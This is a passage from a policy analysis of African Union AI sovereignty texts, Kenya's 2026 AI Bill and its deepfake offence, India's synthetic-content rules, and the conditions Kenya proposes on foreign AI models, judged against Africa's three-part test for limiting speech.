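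"Entire" is also a very high standard. The Institute for Security Studies lists four layers of AI infrastructure: electricity; chips and servers; cooling and buildings; and connections and data. Even rich countries depend on foreign suppliers for some of these. The institute's own definition of AI sovereignty requires only "meaningful autonomy" and can apply to a company or an institution as well as a state.

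Paragraph 10 contains the most specific demands. The ministers stressed the importance of safeguarding "digital and data sovereignty" and of AI that reflects the continent's "values, cultures, diversity, and development priorities". They also wanted governments to promote industrial policies that support data localisation, technology transfer and "disclosure of source code". Their stated purpose was "digital catchup", an economic aim, and they did not mention what chatbots may say or what citizens may read. The paragraph leaves out details that would determine how strict these policies are, such as which data companies must keep locally and who would see the source code.

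It is also unclear what counts as local. The AU was more cautious in 2024, when it asked governments to "address issues of localisation" in their data policies but did not recommend localisation. It wanted regional pools of data and more sharing across African borders, and it listed data sovereignty rules, along with poor bandwidth, among the obstacles to African researchers using powerful computers abroad. If each country kept its data inside its own borders, the pools would be difficult to build and the researchers would be worse off. The conflict is much smaller if data can be stored anywhere in Africa, but the ministers did not choose between national and continental storage.

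The communiqué does not call for censorship, even of disinformation, where such a demand was most likely. Paragraph 12 expresses concern about disinformation, cybercrime, privacy violations and the use of AI as a weapon, then calls for closing the gap in electricity, computing power, data and expertise. An AU policy dialogue in Addis Ababa in May 2025 had taken the same approach. According to PIDA, the AU's infrastructure programme, participants committed to building infrastructure, data, skills and research capacity, partly to reduce AI's risks to society. In the terms of the 1970s debates, these measures aim at a balanced flow of information.

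### The Common African Position

Paragraph 7 concerns a text that does not exist yet, and Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes its slow progress. In June 2024 the Council asked the AU Commission, the union's permanent administration, to study AI's effects on peace, security, democracy and development "as soon as possible". In March 2025 it also asked for a Common African Position and an African Charter on AI. An advisory group with one member from each of Africa's five regions met in Nairobi in December 2025 to discuss its plans, including the Position. In April 2026 the ministers asked the Commission to "expedite" both the study and the Position and submit them to the Council.

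The Council does not appear to have adopted the Position by early December 2026. AI governance was one of four subjects at its meeting with its European Union counterpart in Addis Ababa on 5 November, but the report of the opening carried by allAfrica (2026) does not mention a Position. The AU has continued to make other requests on AI. *African Union Calls for AI Threats and Online Abuse of Women* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the union wants governments to include AI-driven threats in their national plans on women, peace and security.

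A common position is an agreed line for diplomats to take, not a law. The AU already has one on how international law applies in cyberspace, but not yet one on AI. The delay leaves African negotiators without an agreed text to defend, but it also gives the AU time to define "AI sovereignty" and add protections for speech. The vague Belgrade definition of 1980 shows the risk of leaving the term undefined and speech unprotected.

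### Legal force

| Text | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Malabo Convention | Adopted 2014, in force June 2023 | Binds the states that have ratified it |
| Data Policy Framework | 2022 | Guidance |
| Continental AI Strategy | July 2024 | Guidance that states may carry out through their own strategies and laws |
| Peace and Security Council communiqué | April 2026 | Council decisions bind in principle, but this text sets no rule on AI |
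| Common African Position on AI | In preparation | None yet |

The African Union left the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for the Strategy to member states, which are expected to carry it out through national strategies but are not legally bound to do so. It planned to start work in 2025 and 2026, hold a review in 2027 and begin the main projects in 2028.

The communiqué looks stronger, but it contains hardly any decisions for AU members to implement. The ministers acted under Article 7 of the protocol that set up the Council, in which members agree to accept and implement the Council's decisions. The Council uses the same article to authorise peace missions and to impose sanctions after coups. In the communiqué's twenty paragraphs, the ministers "decide" only to remain "actively seized of the matter", a stock phrase for keeping a subject on the agenda. They "emphasise" AI sovereignty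 and "underscore" the importance of digital sovereignty and of policies such as localisation. They ask member states only to speed up the Strategy, and they address their other requests to the Commission. Digital Policy Alert's *Communique on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of regulation, files the text under design and testing standards and names all 55 AU members as implementers, which suggests obligations that the ministers did not create.

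The Malabo Convention, a binding treaty that African leaders adopted in 2014, covers electronic commerce, personal data and cybercrime. It took nine years to get the fifteen ratifications it needed to take effect, and Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Egypt were not among the fifteen. The convention does not mention AI, but parts of it apply to AI, including its limits on decisions about people that rest only on automated processing. It also allows transfers of personal data to countries outside the AU only if those countries protect the data adequately or the national data authority agrees. It does not require companies to store all data locally.

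The convention also contains the AU wording most open to misuse against speech. Its parties must make it a crime to insult people through a computer system because they belong to a group defined by race, ethnic origin, religion or political opinion. A ruling party is a group defined by political opinion, so a prosecutor could try to charge someone who posts an AI-generated video mocking its members. A separate article requires cybersecurity laws to respect the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, freedom of expression, privacy and the right to a fair hearing. A defendant could cite that article, but it would help only if the court were willing to consider it.

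The AU Data Policy Framework of 2022 is not binding. It advises governments on how to collect, protect and share data, and recommends that data move freely and securely between African countries. The Strategy treats the framework as the background for national data policies and calls for any regional arrangement for sharing AI data to comply with both the framework and the convention.

### The old censorship reading

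The AU's AI texts have no equivalent of Article XII of the 1976 Nairobi draft, which would have made states answerable for private news media. They do not require AI companies to be objective or people who publish with AI to hold a licence. In this respect they are much closer to the media declaration that UNESCO adopted in 1978 than to the drafts before it.

Some phrases could still serve a censor:

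- "Harmful" content is a wider category than illegal content, and the Strategy does not define it.
- A right to "accurate" information needs someone to judge accuracy.
- "Cohesion" is a common reason for silencing reports about ethnic violence or disputed elections.
- AI that reflects the continent's "values" raises the question of who states those values. The sponsors of Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023, which makes promoting homosexuality a crime, presented it as a defence of traditional family values.

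These phrases give governments no new powers, but a ministry drafting a bill can quote them as the view of the whole continent, as ministries could once quote UNESCO.

The safeguards are better in the Strategy than in the communiqué. In 2024 the African Union committed itself to the African Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It called for independent institutions to oversee AI and provide redress for rights violations, public consultation on national strategies, and public registers of the AI systems in use. The Strategy does not mention freedom of expression by name, or the three-part test, under which a limit on speech must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. The reference to the African Charter only partly makes up for this, because the Charter protects the right to express opinions "within the law". However, the African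 Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which interprets the Charter, has ruled that a national law cannot simply cancel the right, and has since issued its own principles on free expression.

The African Union Peace and Security Council's text does not contain the words "human rights". The ministers called for "full respect for international law", which includes human rights treaties, but the only branch of law they named was international humanitarian law. That branch governs armed conflict and gives almost no protection to a blogger or a newspaper in peacetime. The Council deals with war, which partly explains the omission, but the omission still matters because supporters of state control relied on a similar general reference to international law in the Belgrade resolution.

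Both AU texts protect speech less than the MacBride report does. On platform rules, the Strategy clearly meets only one of the commission's conditions for restricting speech, that restrictions be consistent with human rights instruments. It does not promise court review, and the institutions it proposes for redress are meant for people harmed by AI, not for people whose posts an official has ordered a company to remove.

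### From optimism to realism

Dersso and Habu (2026) argue in *From Optimism to AI Realism* that the April meeting began a change in how the Council sees AI. Dersso is the founding director of Amani Africa, in Addis Ababa. On their account, the Council began in June 2024 by sharing the general enthusiasm for digital technology and expecting AI to promote peace, stability and development, but by 2026 its members were asking who controls the technology.

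The Council's position changed only modestly between 2024 and 2026. At the 2024 meeting it had already recognised the risks of AI developing without rules, and it asked for the study for that reason. In 2026 the ministers still asked the Commission to bring AI into the AU's early warning system for conflicts, and still saw a use for it in mediation and peacekeeping. Their additions were mostly language about sovereignty, in paragraphs 5 and 10.

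Dersso and Habu also think the Council should look harder at autonomous weapons and drones, data centres' use of water and electricity, and jobs. They want a fuller human rights framework that covers facial recognition, biometric surveillance and "digital authoritarian tools", and they suggest building on what states accepted when they ratified the Malabo Convention. They worry that different AU bodies will produce conflicting AI policies, as has already happened with localisation.

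The gap on human rights means the Council has so far been realistic about only one kind of risk. The ministers were frank about dependence on foreign suppliers, but they did not mention what African governments might do with AI to their own citizens. Amani Africa makes the same criticism in its digest, although it credits the communiqué with including women and youth when the text mentions only youth.

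### Regulating what Africa does not own

The Institute for Security Studies reports a more basic objection from some policymakers and experts, that the AU is trying to regulate something Africa neither owns nor has sovereignty over. Its figures support the point about ownership. Africa generates only 3 per cent of the world's electricity and gets about 80 billion dollars of the 130 to 170 billion it needs in infrastructure investment each year. The institute concludes that African investment at every level is the only path to meaningful sovereignty, and that without it the AU will not achieve its ambitions for governing AI.

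A state can regulate a product without owning it. Countries without car factories still set standards for brakes. In July 2024 Nigeria's consumer protection commission fined Meta, the American owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, 220 million dollars over its handling of users' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine the following April. Nigeria's leverage was its large market, which Meta did not want to lose. A small country has less to bargain with, which is an argument for common African rules and for finishing the Common Position.

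The objection is much stronger against the demand for control. Rules can make a foreign company disclose, store or delete things, but they cannot produce a model that works well in Hausa or keep one running after its owner withdraws it. Both require computers, data and trained people in Africa. The ministers asked the Commission to speed up work on an African fund for AI, but they did not name a sum.

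## Rules on AI-generated content

The African Union left rules on synthetic content to national governments, and several have gone well beyond the literacy campaigns it proposed. Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 would set prison terms of up to two years for some deepfakes, which are AI-made pictures, videos or recordings of people that look or sound real. Governments also have milder measures, which differ in whom they bind and how well they reach content from abroad.

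| Instrument | Whom it mainly binds | Reach over foreign content |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Companies that make or run AI tools, and in India large platforms | Good if the company does business in the country, none over tools that people download and run themselves |
| Takedown duties | Platforms | Good for public posts, poor for encrypted messages |
| Civil liability | Whoever made or published the fake, sometimes the platform | Depends on finding someone to sue |
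| Criminal offences | Users | Poor, since police can rarely arrest anyone abroad |

### A senator's bill

Karen Nyamu, a senator from President William Ruto's party, sponsored the Kenyan bill. The Senate published it on 19 February 2026 and gave it a first reading on 2 April, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). Two weeks before publication, the High Court had issued an order in a petition brought on the grounds that Kenya's lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality, iAfrica reported.

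The bill was Nyamu's own initiative. In *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression*, Orembo (2026) objects that the bill reached the Senate while the ICT ministry was still consulting the public on a national AI policy. In a similar case in 2023, the Robotics Society of Kenya petitioned parliament for a law requiring people working in AI to register with a new body. Technologists objected and the proposal stalled.

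Nyamu had a personal reason to want a law. In November 2024, someone photographed her standing next to another senator, Okiya Omtatah. A fabricated clip that appeared to show the two in an intimate moment then spread across TikTok, Facebook and WhatsApp (Muganda, 2026, *Governing the Ungovernable*).

The bill is now unlikely to pass. The Senate's ICT committee was due to report by 2 May but took until October, when it rejected the bill. Whitehead (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that AI legislation wait for the national policy. The full Senate has yet to act on the recommendation.

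The rejected bill's clauses on content still matter because the committee objected to other parts. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reports that members thought heavy fines, criminal exposure and constant compliance duties would push small local developers out of a young market. A later bill could meet all these objections and keep the deepfake offence unchanged. Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It*, describes the government's own strategy, which combines a dedicated AI bill with tighter cybercrime law. On the day of the Senate news, Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes*, reported a proposal from a government technical committee.

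### The harm governments want to stop

The case for regulation is strongest for sexual deepfakes. Muganda cites estimates that 98 per cent of deepfake videos online are pornographic and that 99 per cent of the people targeted are women. For Kenya, Muganda cites an estimate by KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy network, that 95 per cent of deepfakes target women with obscene content. The worldwide figures seem to come from a 2023 count by Security Hero, a company that reviews identity protection services. They describe what the fakes contain but don't measure how many women are victims. Muganda also cites a finding that 99.3 per cent of women and girls in Kenya have experienced violence through technology, which is hard to believe as a national rate when many of them do not use the internet.

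Martha Karua, who ran for deputy president of Kenya in 2022, faced a campaign of false stories that targeted her as a woman. Many other women candidates stayed off social media during that election, and some gave up online campaigning altogether. If fakes drive women out of public debate, a government that restricts fakes may be protecting free expression as well as limiting it.

Election fakes have also appeared in Africa. On the eve of Nigeria's presidential election in February 2023, a recording spread in which the opposition candidate Atiku Abubakar and two allies seemed to be planning to rig the vote. Fact-checkers concluded that it was fabricated. Kenya votes in August 2027, and Orembo reports that deepfake videos of officials are already circulating there.

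Nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of a national election. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two American computer scientists, reviewed 78 known uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them. But a government can punish someone who tricked people out of voting without proving that the fake changed the result.

### The three-part test

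The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted a Declaration of Principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information in Africa in November 2019. Its central rule is the three-part test, which a limit on speech has to pass in full:

- The limit must be set by law, and the law must be clear enough for people to foresee what it forbids. An independent body must oversee it, and people must be able to appeal to the courts.
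- It must serve a legitimate aim. The Declaration accepts the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order and public health.
- It must be necessary and proportionate. There must be a pressing need, no milder measure that would do the job, and more benefit than harm to expression, counting the penalty as part of the harm.

Requiring the least restrictive measure that works goes beyond what the MacBride commission asked for in 1980, and it is the hardest requirement for most rules on synthetic content to meet.

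The Declaration also calls on states to repeal laws against publishing false news and not to jail people for defamation. It holds that public figures have to tolerate more criticism than others, that governments should not make platforms monitor everything their users post, and that orders to remove content should normally come from a judge.

The Commission uses the Declaration to interpret the African Charter, a treaty that every AU member except Morocco has ratified. The Declaration itself is not a treaty. In Kenya the test has stronger legal backing, because Article 24 of the constitution sets similar conditions for limiting any right, and Kenyan courts can strike down laws that fail them.

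### Labels

A label on AI content can be a visible notice or a hidden mark in the file that software can detect, and Chinese rules require both. Orembo points out that the European Union, China and South Korea all have disclosure rules for AI content, so Kenya is not unusual in wanting them.

The labelling duty in Kenya's bill is narrower than described in many accounts. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, a commentary by the Nairobi law firm Oraro, reproduces the clause in full. The duty applies to providers, who develop high-risk AI systems, and deployers, who put them to use. If a system generates or alters a person's image, voice or likeness, they must obtain that person's explicit consent and ensure the output is clearly labelled. The definition of a deployer excludes people using AI privately.

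Later regulations would decide which systems count as high-risk, and the bill names sectors such as health care, finance, education and public administration. An ordinary image generator does not obviously belong on that list, so the duty might not cover the tools people use to make most deepfakes, and might cover harmless uses instead. If a public broadcaster's translation software counted as high-risk, the broadcaster would need the president's explicit consent before using it to voice his speech in Luo.

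Labeling rules are the mildest of the instruments, since the content stays up and the audience learns something true about it. They pass the three-part test easily when they bind companies and apply to content that could mislead. They also reach foreign companies fairly well. Google and OpenAI already put hidden marks in the images their services generate because governments in several large markets want them.

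People who mean to deceive can avoid labels, however, by running an openly released model that adds none or by taking a screenshot, which removes any metadata. Labels may even help them. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues found that attaching warnings to some false headlines led people to rate the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. The study tested fact-checkers' warnings rather than AI labels, but people who learn to expect labels on fakes could likewise put more trust in unlabeled ones.

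India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026, putting duties for AI-generated content on platforms as well as AI companies. Services that let people create realistic synthetic audio or video must label it and embed a permanent mark where technically feasible. Social media companies with more than five million registered users in India must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and label synthetic content. The definition of synthetic content excludes plain text and routine editing. An earlier draft required visible labels to cover a tenth of the image, but the ministry dropped that requirement after companies objected.

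The Indian duty applies where people see the content, so it covers fakes made abroad as well as those made in India. But it also requires platforms to scan every upload, which is close to the general monitoring that the African Declaration rejects.

### Takedown duties

The same Indian amendment cut the time platforms have to obey a removal order from 36 hours to three. For intimate images, including fakes, the deadline after a complaint fell from 24 hours to two. A platform that does not comply can lose its legal protection against liability for what its users post.

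The two-hour deadline is easy to defend because the person shown can say that she never consented, the picture adds nothing to public debate, and the damage grows every hour. The three-hour deadline is harder to defend because the order may concern political speech, and senior officials as well as courts can issue it. A platform's lawyers can't properly assess a disputed political video in three hours. The company risks far more by leaving the video up than by deleting it, so it will usually delete it.

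In September 2024, the Bombay High Court struck down a 2023 Indian rule that let a government unit declare posts about the government's own business fake or misleading. Platforms that left those posts up risked losing their legal protection. Kunal Kamra, a comedian who makes fun of the government, had challenged the rule.

Takedown duties resemble the old demand for prior consent, except that the state steps in after publication. They work on public posts if the platform values the market enough to comply, but not on encrypted services such as WhatsApp, where the company cannot read the messages. Much of Kenya's political gossip spreads through such services.

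Kenya's bill has no takedown procedure. Risper Onyango, a Kenyan privacy lawyer whom Muganda interviewed, said the drafters never made clear whether they were regulating "the platforms, the users, or the harm itself". A separate 2025 amendment to the cybercrime law gave a government committee the power to have websites and apps blocked if they promote illegal activities.

### Civil liability

A person harmed by a fake can also bring a civil suit against whoever made or published it. The claimant has to prove the case, and the court can award money or order a correction or a stop to publication.

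Kenya already has much of the law needed to regulate AI-generated content. Besides defamation law, it has a Data Protection Act that treats a person's image as personal data. In September 2023 the data protection commissioner fined a Nairobi restaurant 1.85 million shillings for posting a customer's picture without consent. Mugambi Laibuta, a Kenyan lawyer interviewed by Muganda, sees no need for a separate AI commissioner and would have the data protection commissioner and other existing regulators oversee AI.

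Civil law can also silence people, if judges award politicians sums that bloggers cannot pay. The Declaration therefore calls for civil penalties to be proportionate too. Few ordinary victims, however, can afford a lawyer or find out who made the fake. Courts cannot act against anonymous authors abroad, but they may be able to hear claims against foreign companies. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear a claim against Meta over posts that the claimants say Facebook's algorithms spread during the war in northern Ethiopia.

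### Kenya's deepfake offence

The bill would make it a crime to generate, deploy or distribute AI-generated content that uses a person's image, voice or likeness without explicit consent, if the content causes or is likely to cause "harm, misinformation, defamation or infringement of privacy". The maximum penalty is a fine of five million shillings (about 39,000 dollars), two years in prison, or both.

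The bill doesn't require private users to label anything, but this offence applies to any "person". A student can commit it by sharing somebody else's AI picture of a minister, even if he labels it, because the offence depends on consent and likely harm.

The published clause does not require intent to deceive, defame or incite violence, although Orembo describes the offence as covering deepfakes made with that intent. Judges often read a guilty-knowledge requirement into serious offences, and a Kenyan court might do so here, but a student would find out only after being arrested and charged. The bill is more lenient toward company directors, who are guilty only if they knew of their company's offence and did not take proper care to prevent it.

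The bill sets the same maximum penalty for breaking its deepfake clause as for operating a prohibited AI system. Orembo notes that a satirical picture of a politician could carry the same sentence as a government's mass surveillance system. Oraro's lawyers think the bill's penalties are reasonable and proportionate, but that is difficult to accept for the deepfake clause.

People could also be prosecuted for breaching ethical guidelines written by the AI commissioner, which must include measures against misinformation and harm to reputation. A breach that harms an individual would be a crime punishable by up to six months in prison. An appointed official could therefore widen the criminal law on speech without a vote in parliament.

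The drafting is also careless. The penalties apply to offences under section 34, but that section is about public bodies and the offences are in section 35, an error a defence lawyer would raise first. Somebody probably added a clause without renumbering the rest.

The bill has no exception for satire. EU law requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but allows lighter disclosure for work that is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. *Why Kenya's creative & non-profit sectors are sounding the alarm*, by the Bloggers Association of Kenya (BAKE), reports that creators asked the Senate for a safe harbour covering political satire and caricature, art, education and research. The bill would only let the minister make exceptions later for legitimate uses of image manipulation. The minister might never make them, and would have the power to decide which satire of the government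 is legitimate, much as whoever issues press cards decides who is a journalist.

The offence was broad, but it disappointed people who work with victims of sexual fakes. Nyamu conceded on a radio programme in March that the bill did not expressly address online abuse of women, but she thought the consent rule covered it. She is probably right, since a fake nude uses a woman's image without her consent and violates her privacy. Her critics want the harm defined so that police officers will recognise it. Laibuta told Muganda that an officer at an ordinary station would have no idea what the complainant was talking about, and that many victims give up midway.

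A legislature can target this harm without restricting political jokes, as South Africa's did in its Cybercrimes Act of 2020. The Act makes it an offence to send somebody an intimate image of a person without that person's consent, whether the image is "real or simulated". Kenya's cybercrime law already punishes distributing other people's intimate images, and Laibuta favours amending that law over passing a new one. An amendment could cover simulated images by adding a few words.

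### Arrests under the older law

Kenyan police did not need an AI law to go after people for AI pictures. The Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 contained two offences of publishing false information, and Orembo lists several young Kenyans whom the authorities or unknown men pursued over political expression:

- Prosecutors charged David Mokaya, a university student, in 2024 over an AI-generated image of a presidential coffin. A court acquitted him in early 2026.
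- Abductors took Billy Mwangi, a 24-year-old student, in December 2024 after he shared a similar image.
- Police arrested Benson Ashiko in January 2025 for sharing a post that depicted President Ruto's funeral. Prosecutors charged him with publishing false information.
- Police arrested Rose Njeri, a software developer, in May 2025 for building a tool that helped people email their objections to a finance bill to parliament. A magistrate threw out the case the following month.

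Njeri was charged with interfering with a computer system, and the case involved no falsehood. The other cases concern pictures that offended the president's supporters but that almost nobody can have mistaken for news. All four people were Kenyans in Kenya. The foreign companies whose tools and platforms people use for such pictures were not defendants.

On 6 March 2026 Kenya's Court of Appeal struck down the two false information offences. BAKE had challenged 26 provisions of the Act, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Kenya court strikes down 'fake news' sections of cyber law* (2026). Section 22 made it an offence to intentionally publish false, misleading or fictitious data with the intent that others take it as authentic. The maximum penalty was a fine of five million shillings and two years in prison. Section 23 covered false information that causes panic, chaos or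 violence or damages a reputation, and carried up to ten years in prison.

BAKE's *Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act Court Of Appeal judgment summary* (2026) gives the judges' reasons. They called the sections "unguided missiles", broad enough to hit people who forward a message without knowing it is false. They pointed out that authorities once treated Galileo's theories as false. They said the sections put satire, opinion and honest mistakes by journalists at risk, and that civil defamation and Kenya's hate speech law already dealt with the real harms. Their argument about Galileo also counts against the right to "accurate" information that the non-aligned ministers declared in 1976.

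The court granted only part of what the bloggers sought. Police can still obtain warrants to seize computers, demand subscriber details and collect data in real time for up to six months. Section 27, on cyber harassment, also survived, though the High Court has separately suspended parts of it. ARTICLE 19's *Kenya*, a statement by the free expression group that took part in the case, gives the section's maximum penalty as 20 million shillings and ten years in prison.

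The struck-down section 22 carried the same maximum penalty as the deepfake offence in the AI bill, and it at least required an intention to pass the falsehood off as authentic. If section 22 was too vague to be constitutional, the deepfake clause probably is too. Njeri told Muganda that the bill looked like a "backdoor way" of bringing back what the judges had removed. The Senate published the bill fifteen days before the judgment, so the timing does not support a deliberate plan, but passing the bill would have had roughly that effect.

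Kenyan courts have ruled against such offences before. ARTICLE 19 lists a 2016 ruling against an older offence in the communications law and a 2017 ruling against criminal defamation. Parliament passed the Cybercrimes Act a year after the second ruling. The March judgment is not final. Prosecutors have appealed, and on 17 July the Supreme Court of Kenya gave the speaker of the National Assembly more time to appeal, in *The Speaker, National Assembly v The Bloggers Association of Kenya* (2026). The prosecutors and the speaker argue that the judgment leaves false publications unregulated. According to Nation's *Bloggers, LSK and DPP escalate cybercrime law battle to Supreme Court*, the bloggers and their allies are also appealing against the parts they lost.

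In 2022 the court of the West African regional bloc ECOWAS ordered Nigeria to change a cybercrime offence that covered "grossly offensive" and false messages. In 2024 the legislature narrowed the offence to pornographic messages and to messages that the sender knows to be false and sends to cause a breakdown of law and order or threaten life. The new wording is much better, but the security service still charged the activist Omoyele Sowore under the amended Act in September 2025, after he called President Bola Tinubu a criminal on social media.

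### A joke and a false polling date

Suppose a Kenyan student makes and posts an AI picture of the president selling the national airport from a market stall. The picture uses the president's likeness without his consent, so under the deepfake clause a prosecutor would only have to show that it was also likely to defame him by suggesting that he is corrupt.

The clause fails the first part of the three-part test because it doesn't define "harm" or "misinformation". The student can't tell beforehand whether the picture is likely to cause either, and hurt pride might count as harm. The clause passes the second part because protecting a reputation is a legitimate aim. It fails the third part badly because prison for a joke is out of proportion to any harm the president has suffered. He can laugh it off, respond in the national media, or sue, and public figures have to tolerate more ridicule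 than other people.

A realistic picture of the president dead is a harder case, particularly if the caption presents it as breaking news. It might cause panic, and protecting public order is also a legitimate aim. But the president can end the panic by appearing on television, long before a court could hold a hearing.

Two days before the election, a recording might circulate on WhatsApp in opposition towns, in which a voice that sounds like the electoral commission's chair says that polling has moved from Tuesday to Thursday. A law could make it an offence to spread a false date, place or method of voting, knowing that it is false and intending to stop people from voting.

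That law passes all three parts of the test. Its terms are precise, and the date of an election is a matter of public record, so no minister has to decide what is true. It protects other people's right to vote. Milder measures would not be enough, because a correction may not reach everyone in two days and nobody can vote after the polls close. Someone who forwards the message to her family in good faith commits no crime, which addresses the judges' main worry about the old offences. The law is also compatible with the Declaration's call to repeal false news laws, because it punishes cheating people out of a vote, much as fraud laws punish cheating rather than lying itself.

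Kenya's deepfake clause fits this second case poorly. It covers the recording because the voice belongs to a real person who did not consent. But the clause would not apply if the forger used an invented announcer's voice or typed the message, though voters would be deceived in the same way. It would also cover the woman who forwarded the recording to her family. A good law on this would be part of the election code and would not mention AI.

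Brazil's electoral court took a middle course in February 2024, when it adopted rules that require campaigns to label AI content and ban them from using deepfakes to help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown has agreed. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose the right to stand or, if elected, the seat. The rules are strict, but they apply only to election propaganda, and the heaviest penalty falls on people who chose to seek power. The ban probably still fails the three-part test, because it covers obvious parody in a campaign video.

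Even a well-drafted offence is hard to enforce. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the primary. Investigators traced it to Steven Kramer, a political consultant based in the United States. The federal communications regulator fined him six million dollars, but in 2025 a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges. If he had worked from abroad, there might have been nobody to put on trial. The fastest remedy for the false polling date is an electoral commission that people already know how to reach and that can text every phone in the affected towns the same afternoon.

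## Conditions on access to foreign AI models

Governments that want some control over foreign AI models face the same difficulty they once had with satellite television, because the provider is in another country. They can regulate the foreign company, the local businesses that distribute its service, or the network that carries it. Governments tried all three with television, so its history is a fair guide to what the current proposals can achieve.

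### Prior consent for satellite television

UNESCO's declaration of November 1972 said that states should "reach or promote prior agreements" before broadcasting directly to another country's public. This was weaker than requiring prior consent, because a government could promote an agreement by opening talks that failed. The declaration was stricter about advertisements, which needed a specific agreement between the two countries. It also gave each country the right to decide the content of educational programmes broadcast to its people by satellite.

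The UN's outer space committee then spent ten years on a fuller set of principles. It worked by consensus, so the United States could block agreement indefinitely. In December 1982 a group of developing countries took a text to the General Assembly instead, which adopted it by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan voted against it, while Canada and Sweden abstained. Until then the Assembly had adopted its principles on space by consensus.

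Under the resolution, a state that planned or authorised television for viewers abroad was to notify the countries concerned and consult any that asked. The service could begin only after these steps and "on the basis of agreements and/or arrangements". The resolution does not use the words "prior consent", but a receiving state could have claimed a veto by refusing every arrangement. States were also to bear international responsibility for private broadcasters under their jurisdiction, an idea UNESCO had removed from its media declaration four years earlier.

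The resolution had little effect, partly because it was non-binding and lacked Western support. It also covered only television intended for foreign audiences, leaving accidental spillover to the technical rules of the International Telecommunication Union, and it gave a receiving state no recourse if a broadcaster went ahead anyway.

When foreign channels did spread in the 1990s, governments used other means to control them. Saudi Arabia banned private satellite dishes in 1994 and Iran in 1995, but many households in both countries kept theirs. India allowed the channels, and in 1995 required local cable operators to register and follow a programme code. China had more success than any of these countries, without invoking a principle. In 1994 Star TV, a Hong Kong company that had begun broadcasting across Asia in 1991, dropped BBC news from the beam that covered China. Its new owner, Rupert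 Murdoch, wanted to do business there, and the Chinese market had more influence on Star than a resolution that 107 governments had supported.

### Kenya's two texts

Kenya has tried to set conditions on foreign models in its AI bill and a draft AI policy. The bill would create a deepfake offence, but the duties it would put on companies are more relevant here. The ICT ministry opened the draft policy for comment on 21 July 2026 and allowed two weeks, according to Digital Policy Alert. In its *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy* (2026), the ministry named "strategic autonomy" among its aims.

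Issaias and Khaoma, lawyers at the firm Bowmans in Nairobi, point out that the draft policy creates no legal duties. Those would come later, in an AI Governance Act and regulations (Ogada 2026, *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans’ data*). But the draft is now a better guide than the bill to what Kenya may enact, because the Senate committee that turned against the bill wants legislation to wait for the policy (Whitehead).

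### Registration and audits

Registration gives a regulator a list of systems and somebody to question about each one. Under the bill, the AI commissioner would keep a public register of high-risk systems and audit them. Providers and deployers of these systems would have to assess the risks and the effects on human rights before deployment. They would also have to keep records of data inputs, training datasets, outputs and performance for at least five years, and providers would file a compliance report every year. In the text that Oraro reproduces, the commissioner's office could enter premises on reasonable notice and demand documents.

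These duties are easier to enforce against a provider in Kenya than one abroad. A developer in San Francisco has no premises in Nairobi for inspectors to enter and treats its training data as a trade secret. The largest fine for failing to assess a high-risk system is five million shillings, which may be less than a proper assessment would cost. The same fine might close a Kenyan start-up, which inspectors could also visit easily. Ngugi reported that the bill also allowed fines based on turnover, but its text contains none and leaves administrative fines to later regulations.

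The record-keeping rule also endangers privacy, because five years of a chatbot's outputs amount to a record of what people asked it, including about their health and politics. A commissioner who can demand records could read them, and so could a police officer with a warrant.

The bill also doesn't settle which systems are high-risk. CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, criticised its lack of criteria based on how Kenyans already use AI. In an earlier comment on the bill, Bowmans warned that the listed sectors would cover many routine applications. The firm also thought it disproportionate to make every provider, whatever the risk, disclose its system's purpose, limitations, degree of automation and measures against bias. That may be burdensome for a small Kenyan company, but it is the duty large foreign developers could meet most easily, since they already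 publish similar documents about their models.

The Standard's *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill* proposes going further by requiring foreign providers to assess local effects before they deploy any system trained on Kenyan data. Developers train large models on text from all over the web, including Kenyan newspapers and parliamentary debates, so this rule would cover nearly all large models.

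Indonesia has shown that a government can get foreign companies to register by blocking those that don't. It required foreign online services to register, and in July 2022 it blocked several that had missed the deadline, including Yahoo, PayPal and the games shop Steam. It restored access within days to those that registered. Registration also committed companies to removing prohibited content when the government asked.

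Kenya's draft policy comes closer to prior consent than the bill does. According to Ogada, a Kenya AI Safety Institute would assess high-risk systems for bias, security and compliance with ethical standards before they came into wide use. Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s draft AI policy is open for public feedback* also lists independent audits and a record of incidents. An examiner can measure bias in loan decisions by changing the applicant's name and checking whether the decision changes. "Ethical standards" are much vaguer, and an official could stretch them to cover a chatbot's answers about the president. Since 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security review before offering generative AI to the public, and officials there have put politically sensitive questions to the chatbots. The AI Governance Act could prevent this in Kenya by limiting the institute to listed, measurable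 harms.

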